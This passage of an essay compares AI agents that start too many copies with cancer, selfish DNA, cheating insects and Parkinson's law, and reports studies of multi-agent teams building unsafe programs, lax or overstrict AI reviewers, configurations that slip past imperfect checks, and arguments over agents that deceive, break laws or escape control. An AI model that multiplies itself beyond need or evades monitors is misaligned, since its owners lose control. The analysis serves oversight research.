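In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of about $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and the researchers took the single agent's choice as the standard.

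The team had a manager, which divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and no more than 5 for the other two models. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. How a model behaved on its own, or in a team on another task, was therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies would behave.

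Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams, but only 4 points more once the analysis accounted for those three behaviours. But Sonnet 4.6 had each run's result before it read the transcripts, which could have biased its judgements. The same behaviours also explained the gap much less well in the recommender task.

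These agents produced the gap without needing to disobey. Each had a part to build and mostly kept to it, which is usually what an owner wants.

The researchers tried several remedies. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, whether the reviewers were peers, specialists or the manager, and even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat in the sepsis task with the two most capable models. Two other measures worked better:

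- A safety lead: the manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed it to change any file. This raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points over the ordinary team.
- A safety document: the manager wrote down the system's safety requirements before dividing the work. This added 15 points, apparently by making each agent more cautious, since the agents did not test or notice problems more often.

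Together they added 32 points and were the most reliable remedy, although in the recommender task they only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. They also worked best in a third set of tasks, in which teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals and an independent ethics lead replaced the safety lead.

An excess of copies is the same kind of problem as an unsafe program built from sound parts, because no single copy's task includes it. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test copying, but their results suggest that an owner should make one agent responsible for the total number of copies and let it stop copies, instead of asking every copy to monitor the others. That agent's role would be closer to an immune cell's than to a neighbouring tissue cell's, though it would still have the model's blind spots.

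### The cost of too much policing

Immune cells sometimes attack healthy tissue. In type 1 diabetes, T cells destroy the cells of the pancreas that make insulin. The body has molecular brakes that restrain T cells, and many tumours escape attack by activating these brakes. Drugs called checkpoint inhibitors block the brakes, and they have greatly improved the treatment of melanoma and several other cancers. They also commonly cause inflammation of the skin, gut or thyroid, because the same brakes protect healthy tissue.

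AI reviewers face a similar trade-off. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models review 1,090 wrong and 1,090 correct code solutions written by other agents. The lenient reviewers, which included four Claude models and Kimi K3, accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong solutions. The strict ones, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6, rejected 41 to 58% of the correct solutions. Given a wrong and a correct solution to the same request by the same author, the models told them apart in only 4 to 19% of cases. Stricter reviewers mostly rejected more solutions of both kinds, though reviewers with more information about the request might do better.

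Agents that act on a reviewer's mistakes can damage good work. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7's reviews of GPT-5.5's drafts led to 26 repairs and broke 5 drafts that had worked. When the models swapped roles, the reviews led to 3 repairs and broke 13 drafts that had worked.

False alarms are a particular problem while the harmful type is rare. Suppose a reviewer of the 1,000 copies stops 90% of type H and wrongly stops 5% of type L. At the start, it would stop nine H copies and about 50 L copies, so about 85% of those stopped would be harmless. An owner who saw those figures might well switch the reviewer off.

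### What survives treatment

Policing that removes most of a harmful population also changes the makeup of what is left, and cancer treatment gives the clearest evidence of this. Suppose a tumour has a billion cells, of which 1,000 happen to resist a drug, and each round of treatment kills 99.9% of the others. After one round, a million sensitive cells remain alongside the 1,000 resistant ones. After two rounds, the tumour has shrunk to 2,000 cells, but half of them are resistant, and further rounds of the same drug will do little to those.

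The survivors may also grow faster than before, because the sensitive cells no longer compete with them for space and nutrients. Biologists call this competitive release. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, describe it with an equation from ecology in which the growth rate of resistant cells is proportional to

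1 − (*R* + α*S*)/*K*

Here *R* and *S* are the numbers of resistant and sensitive cells, *K* is the number the tissue can support, and α is how strongly each sensitive cell holds back the resistant ones. If *K* is 10,000, α is 1.5, and there are 100 resistant cells and 5,000 sensitive ones, the resistant cells grow at 24% of their maximum rate. If treatment removes all the sensitive cells, the rate rises to 99%.

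In adaptive therapy, doctors try to use this competition to control a tumour for as long as possible, rather than to remove it. They give enough of a drug to shrink the tumour, then stop while many sensitive cells are still alive. Resistance usually puts a cell at a disadvantage, such as the energy it uses to pump the drug out, so without the drug the sensitive cells should outgrow the resistant ones. When the tumour returns to its original size, the drug should still work.

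Zhang and colleagues tested this at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, in men whose prostate cancer had spread and no longer responded to standard hormone treatment. The drug, abiraterone, blocks testosterone production. The doctors tracked the tumours by measuring PSA, a protein that prostate cells release into the blood. They stopped the drug when PSA had fallen by more than half and restarted it when PSA returned to its starting level. The comparison group took abiraterone continuously.

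| Result by January 2022 | Adaptive therapy (17 men) | Continuous treatment (16 men) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median time until the cancer progressed | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Still in the trial without progression | 4 | 0 |
| Still alive | 7 | 0 |

The men on adaptive therapy also spent 46% of their time in the trial off the drug.

These are large differences, but the trial did not assign patients at random. The men in the comparison group had chosen continuous treatment, and the researchers identified them from hospital records. *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial* (Mistry, 2021) criticised the trial's first report, which covered 11 patients, for omitting blood measurements that help to predict how patients on abiraterone will fare. Without those measurements, the adaptive group might simply have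 been healthier. The report also compared its patients, all of whom had already responded to the drug, with those in an earlier trial who had not yet taken it. Mistry concluded that patients should stay on continuous treatment until a randomised trial showed otherwise.

*Response to Mistry* showed that the two groups had similar PSA levels, tumour grades and sites of spread. The researchers acknowledged that the comparison was not randomised and that doctors had not routinely measured the blood marker LDH in the comparison group. The later results address the complaint about the earlier trial, since every man in both groups had responded to abiraterone, but the groups are still small and self-selected. The trial's results are promising for adaptive therapy but do not establish that it works better.

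Earlier trials of intermittent hormone treatment had found no advantage over continuous treatment. Zhang and colleagues argue that those trials began with about eight months of uninterrupted treatment, which would have killed nearly all the sensitive cells. They ran simulations that support this explanation, but only after the results were known.

A randomised trial comparing adaptive and continuous treatment with abiraterone or a similar drug may settle the matter. ANZUP's *ANZadapt* page gives a target of 84 patients in Australia and New Zealand and lists the trial as in follow-up, without results. In *Bringing evolutionary cancer therapy to the clinic*, Soboleva, Grossmann and colleagues (2025) list other trials under way in melanoma, skin cancer, ovarian cancer and a soft-tissue cancer. They also warn that letting a tumour regrow gives it more chances to mutate and spread.

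The theory behind adaptive therapy assumes that sensitive and resistant cells mainly compete, which isn't always true. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* (Capp, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes resistant bowel cancer cells whose signals make their sensitive neighbours more resistant too. Salzet adds that some cells survive treatment by temporarily changing their state, without mutating.

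### What a partial check selects for among agents

An imperfect check selects for copies that escape it only if the reviewer misses the same kind of task each time. A reviewer that misses needless follow-up tasks at random only slows type H down, as random approval does. Correlated errors are therefore more serious in a population that evolves than in a single review. When all the reviewers are copies of one model, they may miss the same kind of task in every cycle.

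Suppose the ten H copies in the 1,000-copy example include five each of two varieties. Both varieties open needless follow-up tasks at the same rate, but reviewers catch 90% of the first variety's tasks and 10% of the second's. Each copy of the first variety then leaves an average of 1.01 successors per cycle, and each copy of the second leaves 1.09. The reviewers catch half of all needless tasks at the start but only 12% after 48 cycles, because the second variety then outnumbers the first by 39 to 1. Neither the reviewers nor the varieties have changed.

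The owner can detect this by regularly checking a random sample of work with another method, preferably human review or a different kind of test. The number of problems the reviewers report is a poor substitute, because a low number could mean that there is little excess copying or that most of it goes unnoticed.

Adaptive therapy carries over less well to AI agents. It relies on resistant cells reproducing less well than sensitive ones when the drug is absent, and a configuration whose needless tasks escape notice may have no such disadvantage. Doctors also use it because they can't replace all of a patient's cells, whereas an owner can stop every copy and restart from a checked master. The owner therefore has much less reason to tolerate a harmful lineage to suppress a worse one.

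This drift also requires inherited differences. If every copy starts fresh from the same master, a check that catches 50% of needless tasks in the first cycle should still catch about 50% in the hundredth. Selection can return if the owner uses the reviewers' verdicts to choose or revise the master, because the next master may be the candidate whose faults the reviewers could not detect.

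## Where does the comparison with cancer break down?

The case for copying the body's defences against cancer depends on one account of the disease, in which selection favours cells that stop cooperating. Some biologists and philosophers reject parts of that account. Owners also differ from bodies, and other kinds of unwanted multiplication may be a better comparison for obedient agents than a tumour is.

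### Do cancer cells really cheat?

A tumour normally dies with its host, so its cells contribute nothing to later generations of bodies, however fast they divide. The biologist Andy Gardner, and separately Max Shpak and Jie Lu, have argued that this makes cancer an evolutionary dead end. They do not consider it a true case of multilevel selection, in which selection among the parts of a group can work against selection among whole groups. They also object to calling cancer cells cheats and to comparing the body's defences with how social groups suppress cheating.

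The conference talk abstract *Should cancer be viewed through the lens of social evolution theory?* (2022) calls the dead-end argument "powerful but not decisive". In *Cancer and the Levels of Selection* (2024), the philosopher Samir Okasha thinks the idea of a conflict between cells and organisms can still hold despite this argument, because cancer seems to be linked to how multicellular life evolved. Body cells descend from free-living cells that reproduced for themselves, and a tumour may revive the conflict that early bodies had to suppress.

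This dispute matters little to an owner. It concerns evolution over many generations of bodies, but a patient can die from a few decades of selection among cells, and the owner of the 1,000 copies loses a tenth of the output within 48 cycles. A lineage of agents can also outlast the project it started in. A skill file can move to another owner's system, much as one venereal tumour of dogs has passed from dog to dog for thousands of years.

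Other critics accept that selection acts on cancer cells but doubt that it explains much. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats natural selection as a matter of degree. In what he calls paradigmatic cases, success depends mainly on an individual's own traits, and selection can build complex features over many generations. Germain (2012), in *Cancer cells and adaptive explanations*, argued that cancer cells meet only the minimal conditions for natural selection. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* explains that how often a cancer cell divides depends heavily on its position and the nutrients around it, and that many of its abilities already exist in healthy tissue. For example, a tumour gets its blood supply through the same process that healthy tissue uses to grow vessels. Lean and Plutynski (2016), in *The evolution of failure*, replied that how Darwinian a cancer looks depends on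 the scale of the analysis.

Excess copying needs only the minimal kind of selection, because opening an extra follow-up task is not a complex ability. The point about surroundings matters more, because a configuration's advantage can depend on the job. If one configuration leaves 1.1 times as many successors as another on research jobs, but the ratio is reversed on repair jobs, neither gains in the long run when the work alternates between the two. The 1,000-copy example gave type H the same advantage in every cycle, but the tests with overloaded and threatened services suggest that real copying habits may be less consistent.

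In *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, Marta Bertolaso and Anna Maria Dieli raise a more basic doubt. They suspect that biologists have seen selection at work in advanced cancers and wrongly assumed it was also at work in the early stages. Many of the gene networks that drive cell division also restrain it, so a single cancer-related mutation may give a cell no net advantage.

That doubt was reasonable in 2017, but Lawson and colleagues' cheek swabs have since weakened it. But the clones that selection favours in healthy tissue often never become cancers, so selection's role in starting tumours remains less certain than its existence.

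### When the surroundings are at fault

The biologists Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein assume, contrary to most cancer researchers, that every cell divides by default. Under their tissue organisation field theory, most cells in a body don't divide because the surrounding tissue restrains them. They argue that cancer begins when something disrupts the exchange of signals between an organ's working cells and the supporting tissue around them, and that it can reverse if the exchange recovers.

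Their group tested this in 2004 with rats. The researchers removed the milk-producing cells from mammary glands, treated the cells, the rats or both with a carcinogen, and implanted cells in the cleared glands. Tumours grew only in rats that had received the carcinogen, whether or not the implanted cells had been treated. Healthy surroundings can also make tumour cells develop normally. In 1975 Beatrice Mintz and Karl Illmensee injected cells from a mouse tumour into early mouse embryos. Some of the embryos became healthy mice in which descendants of the tumour cells formed normal tissues.

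The theory does less well with inherited cancers. Children who inherit a faulty copy of the gene RB1 have a very high risk of retinoblastoma, a cancer of the eye, which is hard to explain without starting from the gene. Bertolaso and Dieli accept this but think the theory gives a better account of cancers that do not run in families.

AI agents have the opposite default, because a model does nothing until something runs it. The theory is still useful to an owner because it suggests a surplus of agents might come from the system around them. In the overloaded-service test, slow readings seem to have led some agents to start more copies than they needed. Replacing those agents with copies of a checked master would not have fixed the readings.

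An owner could separate the two causes with a swap like the one in the rat experiment, running the current configurations in a fresh system and the original master in the old one. If the master also starts too many helpers in the old system, the surroundings are at least part of the cause. If the current configurations still start too many in the fresh system and the master does not in the old one, the habit is inherited.

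### Copies that stay in contact

The biologist Michael Levin also places the fault outside the single cell, but in how cells communicate. *From Cancer to AI Alignment* (Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin, 2026) describes cells as joined by gap junctions, small channels that carry electrical signals. The pattern of voltages across a tissue acts as a target for the tissue's shape. When an axolotl, a kind of salamander, loses part of a limb, its cells rebuild the missing part and then stop.

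A cell that loses its connections, through a mutation or lasting stress, can no longer respond to that target. It goes back to behaving like a single-celled organism, which mostly feeds, moves and divides. Levin describes this as a change in the size of the cell's goals, where a goal is any state a system works to restore, such as the temperature set on a thermostat. On this view, cancer cells are no more selfish than healthy ones, but "just have smaller selves". Lyons and colleagues cite experiments in which changes to the electrical signals prevented or reversed tumours, though this does not show that lost connections cause most human cancers.

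If Levin is right, contact with the owner can keep copies safe only when it includes information about when to stop. A copy can receive and follow every instruction its owner sends without learning how many other copies are running or how many the owner needs. Such a copy has no equivalent of the signal that a limb is complete.

Supplying that signal would limit the total, but it would not necessarily stop selection. Suppose the owner wants about 1,000 copies and shows every copy the current total. One type starts a successor only when fewer than 1,000 are running, while another interprets the instruction more loosely and starts one when fewer than 1,050 are running. As copies finish and stop, the looser type fills the gaps and keeps the total close to 1,050. The stricter type is never shown a total below 1,000, so it starts no successors and disappears. The owner has only 5% more copies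 than planned, but all of them are the looser type. If a variant with a limit of 1,100 then appeared, it would replace the looser type in the same way.

An owner can test whether a single copy of an agent follows instructions. Lyons and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that alignment belongs to a whole system, and that it is meaningless to ask whether one agent is aligned in isolation. But they are right about population size, which no single copy controls.

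They also propose using prices to make each agent's behaviour reflect its effects on others. An owner could pay each lineage for its useful work and charge it for every copy. If a copy of type H cost 0.9 units to run and did work worth 0.8, H could not pay for its own growth. The scheme works only if the owner can value the work correctly. If the owner overvalued H's work by an eighth, H would break even.

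### Owners have no evolutionary history

Laplane and colleagues attribute the body's tumour suppression to natural selection among organisms. Those with weaker defences were more likely to die before they had finished reproducing, so they left fewer offspring. This process adds safeguards slowly. If a new defence cut the chance of dying of cancer before reproducing from 1% to 0.5%, animals with it would leave about 0.5% more offspring. Even if they always passed it on, the defence would take about 1,800 generations to spread from 1% of the population to 99%.

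Owners have no such history, so there is no reason to expect their systems to already have the right limits. A person who installs a coding agent mostly gets the defaults its developer chose, but those can change quickly, as Claude Code's depth limit did.

Natural selection does little to prevent cancers of old age, but an owner can plan for problems that would appear late, such as by setting a limit in advance for one expected in the thousandth cycle. An owner can also stop every copy at once, which a body cannot do with its cells.

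However, foresight gives an owner an advantage over evolution only for problems the owner thinks to look for. Natural selection preserves defences that work, whether or not any animal understands them. The owner of the 1,000 copies has to think of counting follow-up tasks, or of comparing the current mix of configurations with the original one, because total output gives little early warning.

Markets could in principle give owners something like an evolutionary history. Firms that wasted enough money on surplus agents would fail, and new firms would copy the settings of the survivors. But surplus agents will rarely be the main reason a firm fails, so this selection would be weak. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes how humans and AI could evolve as one unit if children inherited the relationship, for example by receiving devices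 that carried algorithms copied from their parents' devices. Ordinary owners and agents have no such arrangement.

This difference also affects what "cooperation" means. A body cell's restraint evolved because it helps the germ line, which carries the same genes. An agent's restraint comes from training and instructions, and its configuration can survive the owner's bankruptcy. Obedient agents multiply too much because the owner gave them incomplete rules, not because an evolved partnership broke down.

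### Natural selection or breeding?

A separate dispute is over whether AI systems undergo natural selection at all, or whether people breed them. Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition between companies and between states to weaken human control. He imagines firms giving their agents different constraints, with some replacing "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Agents with looser constraints have more options, so they tend to outperform the others, and rival firms copy them. As people hand over more decisions, they also lose influence over the next generation's traits. He concludes that the most successful agents will be selfish, meaning they will advance their own interests with little regard for humans.

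Some of Hendrycks's agents break the law and deceive people, unlike one owner's obedient copies. But looser constraints can help a configuration spread even if every constraint is lawful and every copy respects it. For example, "start a helper when the task requires one" is tighter than "start a helper when it might speed up the work". If the owner rewards speed and ignores cost, the second wording will spread.

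Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Hendrycks moves from a broad definition of natural selection to a narrow one. Lewontin's conditions cover the breeding of dogs as well as the evolution of wolves. Only blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, whereas many breeds of dog are docile because people wanted docile dogs. In their account, domestication differs from the feral state in who controls reproduction. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy and which to drop, selection should favour whatever they want. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which reproduced without supervision and competed for resources could become very dangerous.

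By that test, an owner's agents can be only partly domesticated. The owner chooses the model and the permissions, but agents often decide when to start a subagent and which type to use. Boudry and Friederich mention the similar case of house cats, which live with people but usually choose their own mates. Agents could obey their owner perfectly and still have about that much control over their own reproduction.

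Breeding can also have unintended results. Charles Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a chosen trait, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. An owner who keeps the configurations that complete the most tasks is practising unconscious selection, and may be breeding type H.

The dispute continued in April 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They expect ecosystem scenarios to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, as such scenarios have in very simple digital systems.

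In Tierra, a system the ecologist Tom Ray built around 1990, small programs copied themselves inside a computer and competed for memory and processing time. Ray's first program had 80 instructions. Parasites with only 45 soon appeared, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. Every program ran its instructions, so Tierra shows that selection for copying can happen without disobedience. But Ray introduced random mutations on purpose and gave the programs no useful work, whereas an owner's agents start with work to do and their model weights copy exactly.

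Müller and colleagues also think that the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, animal breeders have mostly selected for traits that do not affect control, while AI developers select for intelligence, which may make control harder. Selecting for performance could similarly favor copying. An owner who selects agents for speed on large jobs may also favor those that readily start helpers, because helpers often make such jobs faster.

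In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the essay he condensed into a letter to PNAS, Boudry answered that AI remains thoroughly domesticated. He pointed out that even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, human-made tests largely determine which agents become parents. He added that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control.

Müller and colleagues objected that selection happens at several stages, so later users can undo what a developer selected for. Boudry replied that many breeders with different aims are still breeders. That is a good answer when a person chooses at each stage, but among an owner's agents, selection may happen at one stage without anyone choosing.

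Suppose the owner of the 1,000 copies reassigns places in proportion to useful work, but only once every ten cycles. Between these reviews, copies start their own successors as before. The odds of H to L rise by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, and the review then multiplies them by 0.8, so they still roughly double every ten cycles. H reaches half the population after about 63 cycles instead of 48. To make H decline, the owner would have to hold a review at least every second cycle. An owner can therefore breed agents quite competently at each review and still fail to stop H from spreading, because selection between reviews can outweigh the breeding.

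PNAS published the letter in July with a response by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), *Reply to Boudry*. They argued that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare failures. They also cited reports of AI systems copying themselves without explicit prompting, and called for precaution because the worst outcome would be catastrophic.

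Rare failures are a serious problem when an owner runs many copies of an agent. A configuration that fails in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 tests without failing, and an owner who then ran 1,000 copies could expect about ten failures in every cycle. The evidence that AI systems can copy themselves matters less here than whether an owner's agents start more copies than the work needs, since they already have permission to start copies.

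Later in July, Boudry objected in *What Does AI Want?* that the precautionary principle ignores what is lost by delaying a useful technology. He also pointed out that breeders worked for thousands of years without understanding genetics. His main argument is that AI systems have no interests of their own. Deceptive markings benefit a moth by helping its genes spread, but he argues that a deployed language model gains nothing from deceiving anyone because succeeding at it does not affect the model's future copies.

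That may be true of a model's weights, but it is not always true of the rest of a configuration. If an agent's saved notes lead it to open more follow-up tasks, and each new copy inherits the notes, then its behaviour affects how many copies carry them. Boudry is right that this would not give obedient agents a drive to dominate, but an owner can have too many agents even if none of them has that drive.

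Müller and colleagues recommend absolute and complete human control over AI reproduction. This is probably stricter than one owner needs, since resetting only some of type H's successors is enough to stop its spread. Complete control makes more sense for agents that could escape, because one escaped agent might start a population that no one could control.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, offer a more practical test. They would ask of any system of agents whether it can "become a lineage", and would look for five properties:

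- The system can create new instances by itself.
- Prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next.
- Something changes them, such as rewriting or fine-tuning.
- Rewards, benchmarks, use or survival favour some variants over others.
- The agents can reach outside resources, such as browsers or cloud computers.

Long-lived coding agents that share saved skills could have all five features on the list without breaking a rule. The list would therefore catch obedient copies, which tests for deception would miss. Its weakness is that it does not distinguish selection by the owner's own criteria from selection that the owner has not noticed. For excess copying, that difference decides whether the owner gains or loses.

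### Cancer in forum arguments

Writers on AI safety forums such as LessWrong have also compared AI with cancer, but most of them describe a different problem, in which an agent or part of a larger system acquires goals that conflict with its designer's and then grows at the designer's expense. One response would be to test agents for changed goals, but Type H would pass at both cycle 0 and cycle 96 because its behaviour never changes.

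Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* lists cancer among many cases in which competition rewards those who sacrifice a shared good. A cell that puts its resources into copying itself flourishes until it takes over the body and the body dies, without anyone intending the result. But most of Alexander's examples persist because no one can change the rules for all the competitors. An owner of obedient agents can, so the danger is mainly that the owner does not notice the runaway selection in time.

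Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) opens with a story that also fits obedient agents fairly well, although he uses it to introduce a different danger. In Goethe's poem, a sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water but has forgotten the spell that stops it. When he splits the broom with an axe, both halves carry on fetching water. The brooms do exactly what he asked, but there are soon too many of them. The story involves no selection, because both halves behave the same.

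### Selfish DNA

In 1980, Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza and, in a separate paper, Leslie Orgel and Francis Crick argued in *Nature* that some DNA spreads within genomes simply because it is good at getting copied. Nearly half of the human genome comes from such sequences, which can insert new copies of themselves elsewhere in a cell's DNA. One kind, Alu, has more than a million copies, although it has no genes for the enzymes that copy it and depends on those of another kind.

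Selfish DNA can spread even if it harms the organism, provided the organism reproduces sexually. An ordinary gene on one chromosome of a pair passes to half of the offspring. Suppose an element copies itself onto the other chromosome too, so that it passes to all of them. If carriers are rare and leave 1 − *s* times as many offspring as other individuals, the number of carriers changes each generation by a factor of

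2(1 − *s*)

The element therefore spreads as long as *s* is below one half. In a species that reproduces only by cloning, the element could not move into other lineages this way, and the harm would put it at a selective disadvantage.

A shared skill library lets a piece of text move from one lineage of agents to another, much as sex does for genes. A line such as "ask a second agent to check every change" could spread to hundreds of configurations without any agent disobeying. Each use might take so few resources that nobody would bother to remove the line. The spread of genes through sex is a better model than cancer for habits that pass between agents already running. But it describes how text multiplies, and the number of agents rises only if the text happens to encourage copying them.

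### Cheating lineages of bees and ants

Some insects offer a closer parallel because whole individuals copy themselves. Workers of the Cape honeybee of South Africa can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into females almost identical to their mother. In 1990 beekeepers moved Cape bees into the range of another subspecies. The descendants of a single Cape worker then spread through the other bees' colonies, where they laid eggs and did little work. Many thousands of infested colonies dwindled and died. Biologists have called this lineage a social cancer.

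The Japanese ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus* has no queens, and its ordinary workers reproduce by cloning while young and do other work later. Shigeto Dobata and colleagues found a separate lineage of larger ants that lay more eggs and rarely help. Like type H, these cheats increase their share of the population inside a colony while reducing what it produces, so colonies with many of them raise fewer young.

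Clonal insects therefore match the 1,000-copy example in most respects, including distinct types, faithful inheritance, unequal reproduction and harm to the group. They match it less well on obedience, because the cheating ants avoid the work that other ants do and the parasitic bees invade colonies they don't belong to. An H copy belongs to its owner's population and carries out every task it receives, but it causes trouble for the owner by also creating tasks.

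### Parkinson's law

The historian C. Northcote Parkinson described this kind of growth in *The Economist* in 1955. His essay is famous for the law that work expands to fill the time available, but most of it is about the growth of offices. He argued that offices grow because officials want more subordinates but not more rivals, and because they make work for one another.

Parkinson imagined an overworked official, A, who appoints two assistants, C and D, so that neither can become a rival. When C complains of overwork, A gives C two assistants and must then give D two as well. Seven people now do what one did before, though none of them is lazy or breaks a rule. They are all busy drafting, passing on and correcting one another's papers, and A goes home later than ever.

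For evidence, Parkinson used figures from the British navy and the Admiralty, the department that ran it.

| | 1914 | 1928 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large warships in commission | 62 | 20 | −68% |
| Officers and men | 146,000 | 100,000 | −32% |
| Dockyard workers | 57,000 | 62,439 | +10% |
| Dockyard officials and clerks | 3,249 | 4,558 | +40% |
| Admiralty officials | 2,000 | 3,569 | +78% |

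In 1914 the Admiralty had 32 officials for each large warship, and by 1928 it had 178. The number of officials grew by about 4% a year while the fleet shrank. Parkinson thought this growth would have been much the same with no sailors at all.

The figures are striking, but they do not prove his explanation. A count of large warships leaves out submarines and naval aircraft, which were much more important in 1928 than in 1914. Managing a modern navy may also have taken more work even as the fleet shrank. The essay is also partly a joke and includes a mock formula for staff growth.

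Parkinson's first cause of bureaucratic growth, that officials want subordinates rather than rivals, does not apply well to AI agents, because they do not compete for promotion. His second, that officials make work for each other, does not depend on ambition and could apply to agents. A reviewer's comments lead to revisions, the revisions need another review, and an agent with permission to delegate may start a helper for each. An owner could check for this as Parkinson did, by comparing the number of agents with some measure of what reaches users.

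Of the three rivals, Parkinson's law best fits excess copying without disobedience. Parkinson's officials follow the rules and work hard, yet their number no longer depends on the amount of work outside the office. As long as the agents share the same habits, Parkinson's law also fits better than cancer. But it cannot explain a change in the mix of agents, because the officials all behave alike and none inherits a greater tendency to appoint assistants. The clonal ants and cancer are better comparisons when one configuration is displacing another. The evidence so far comes from individual agents that start too many helpers, which looks more like Parkinson's account of the Admiralty than like a tumour.
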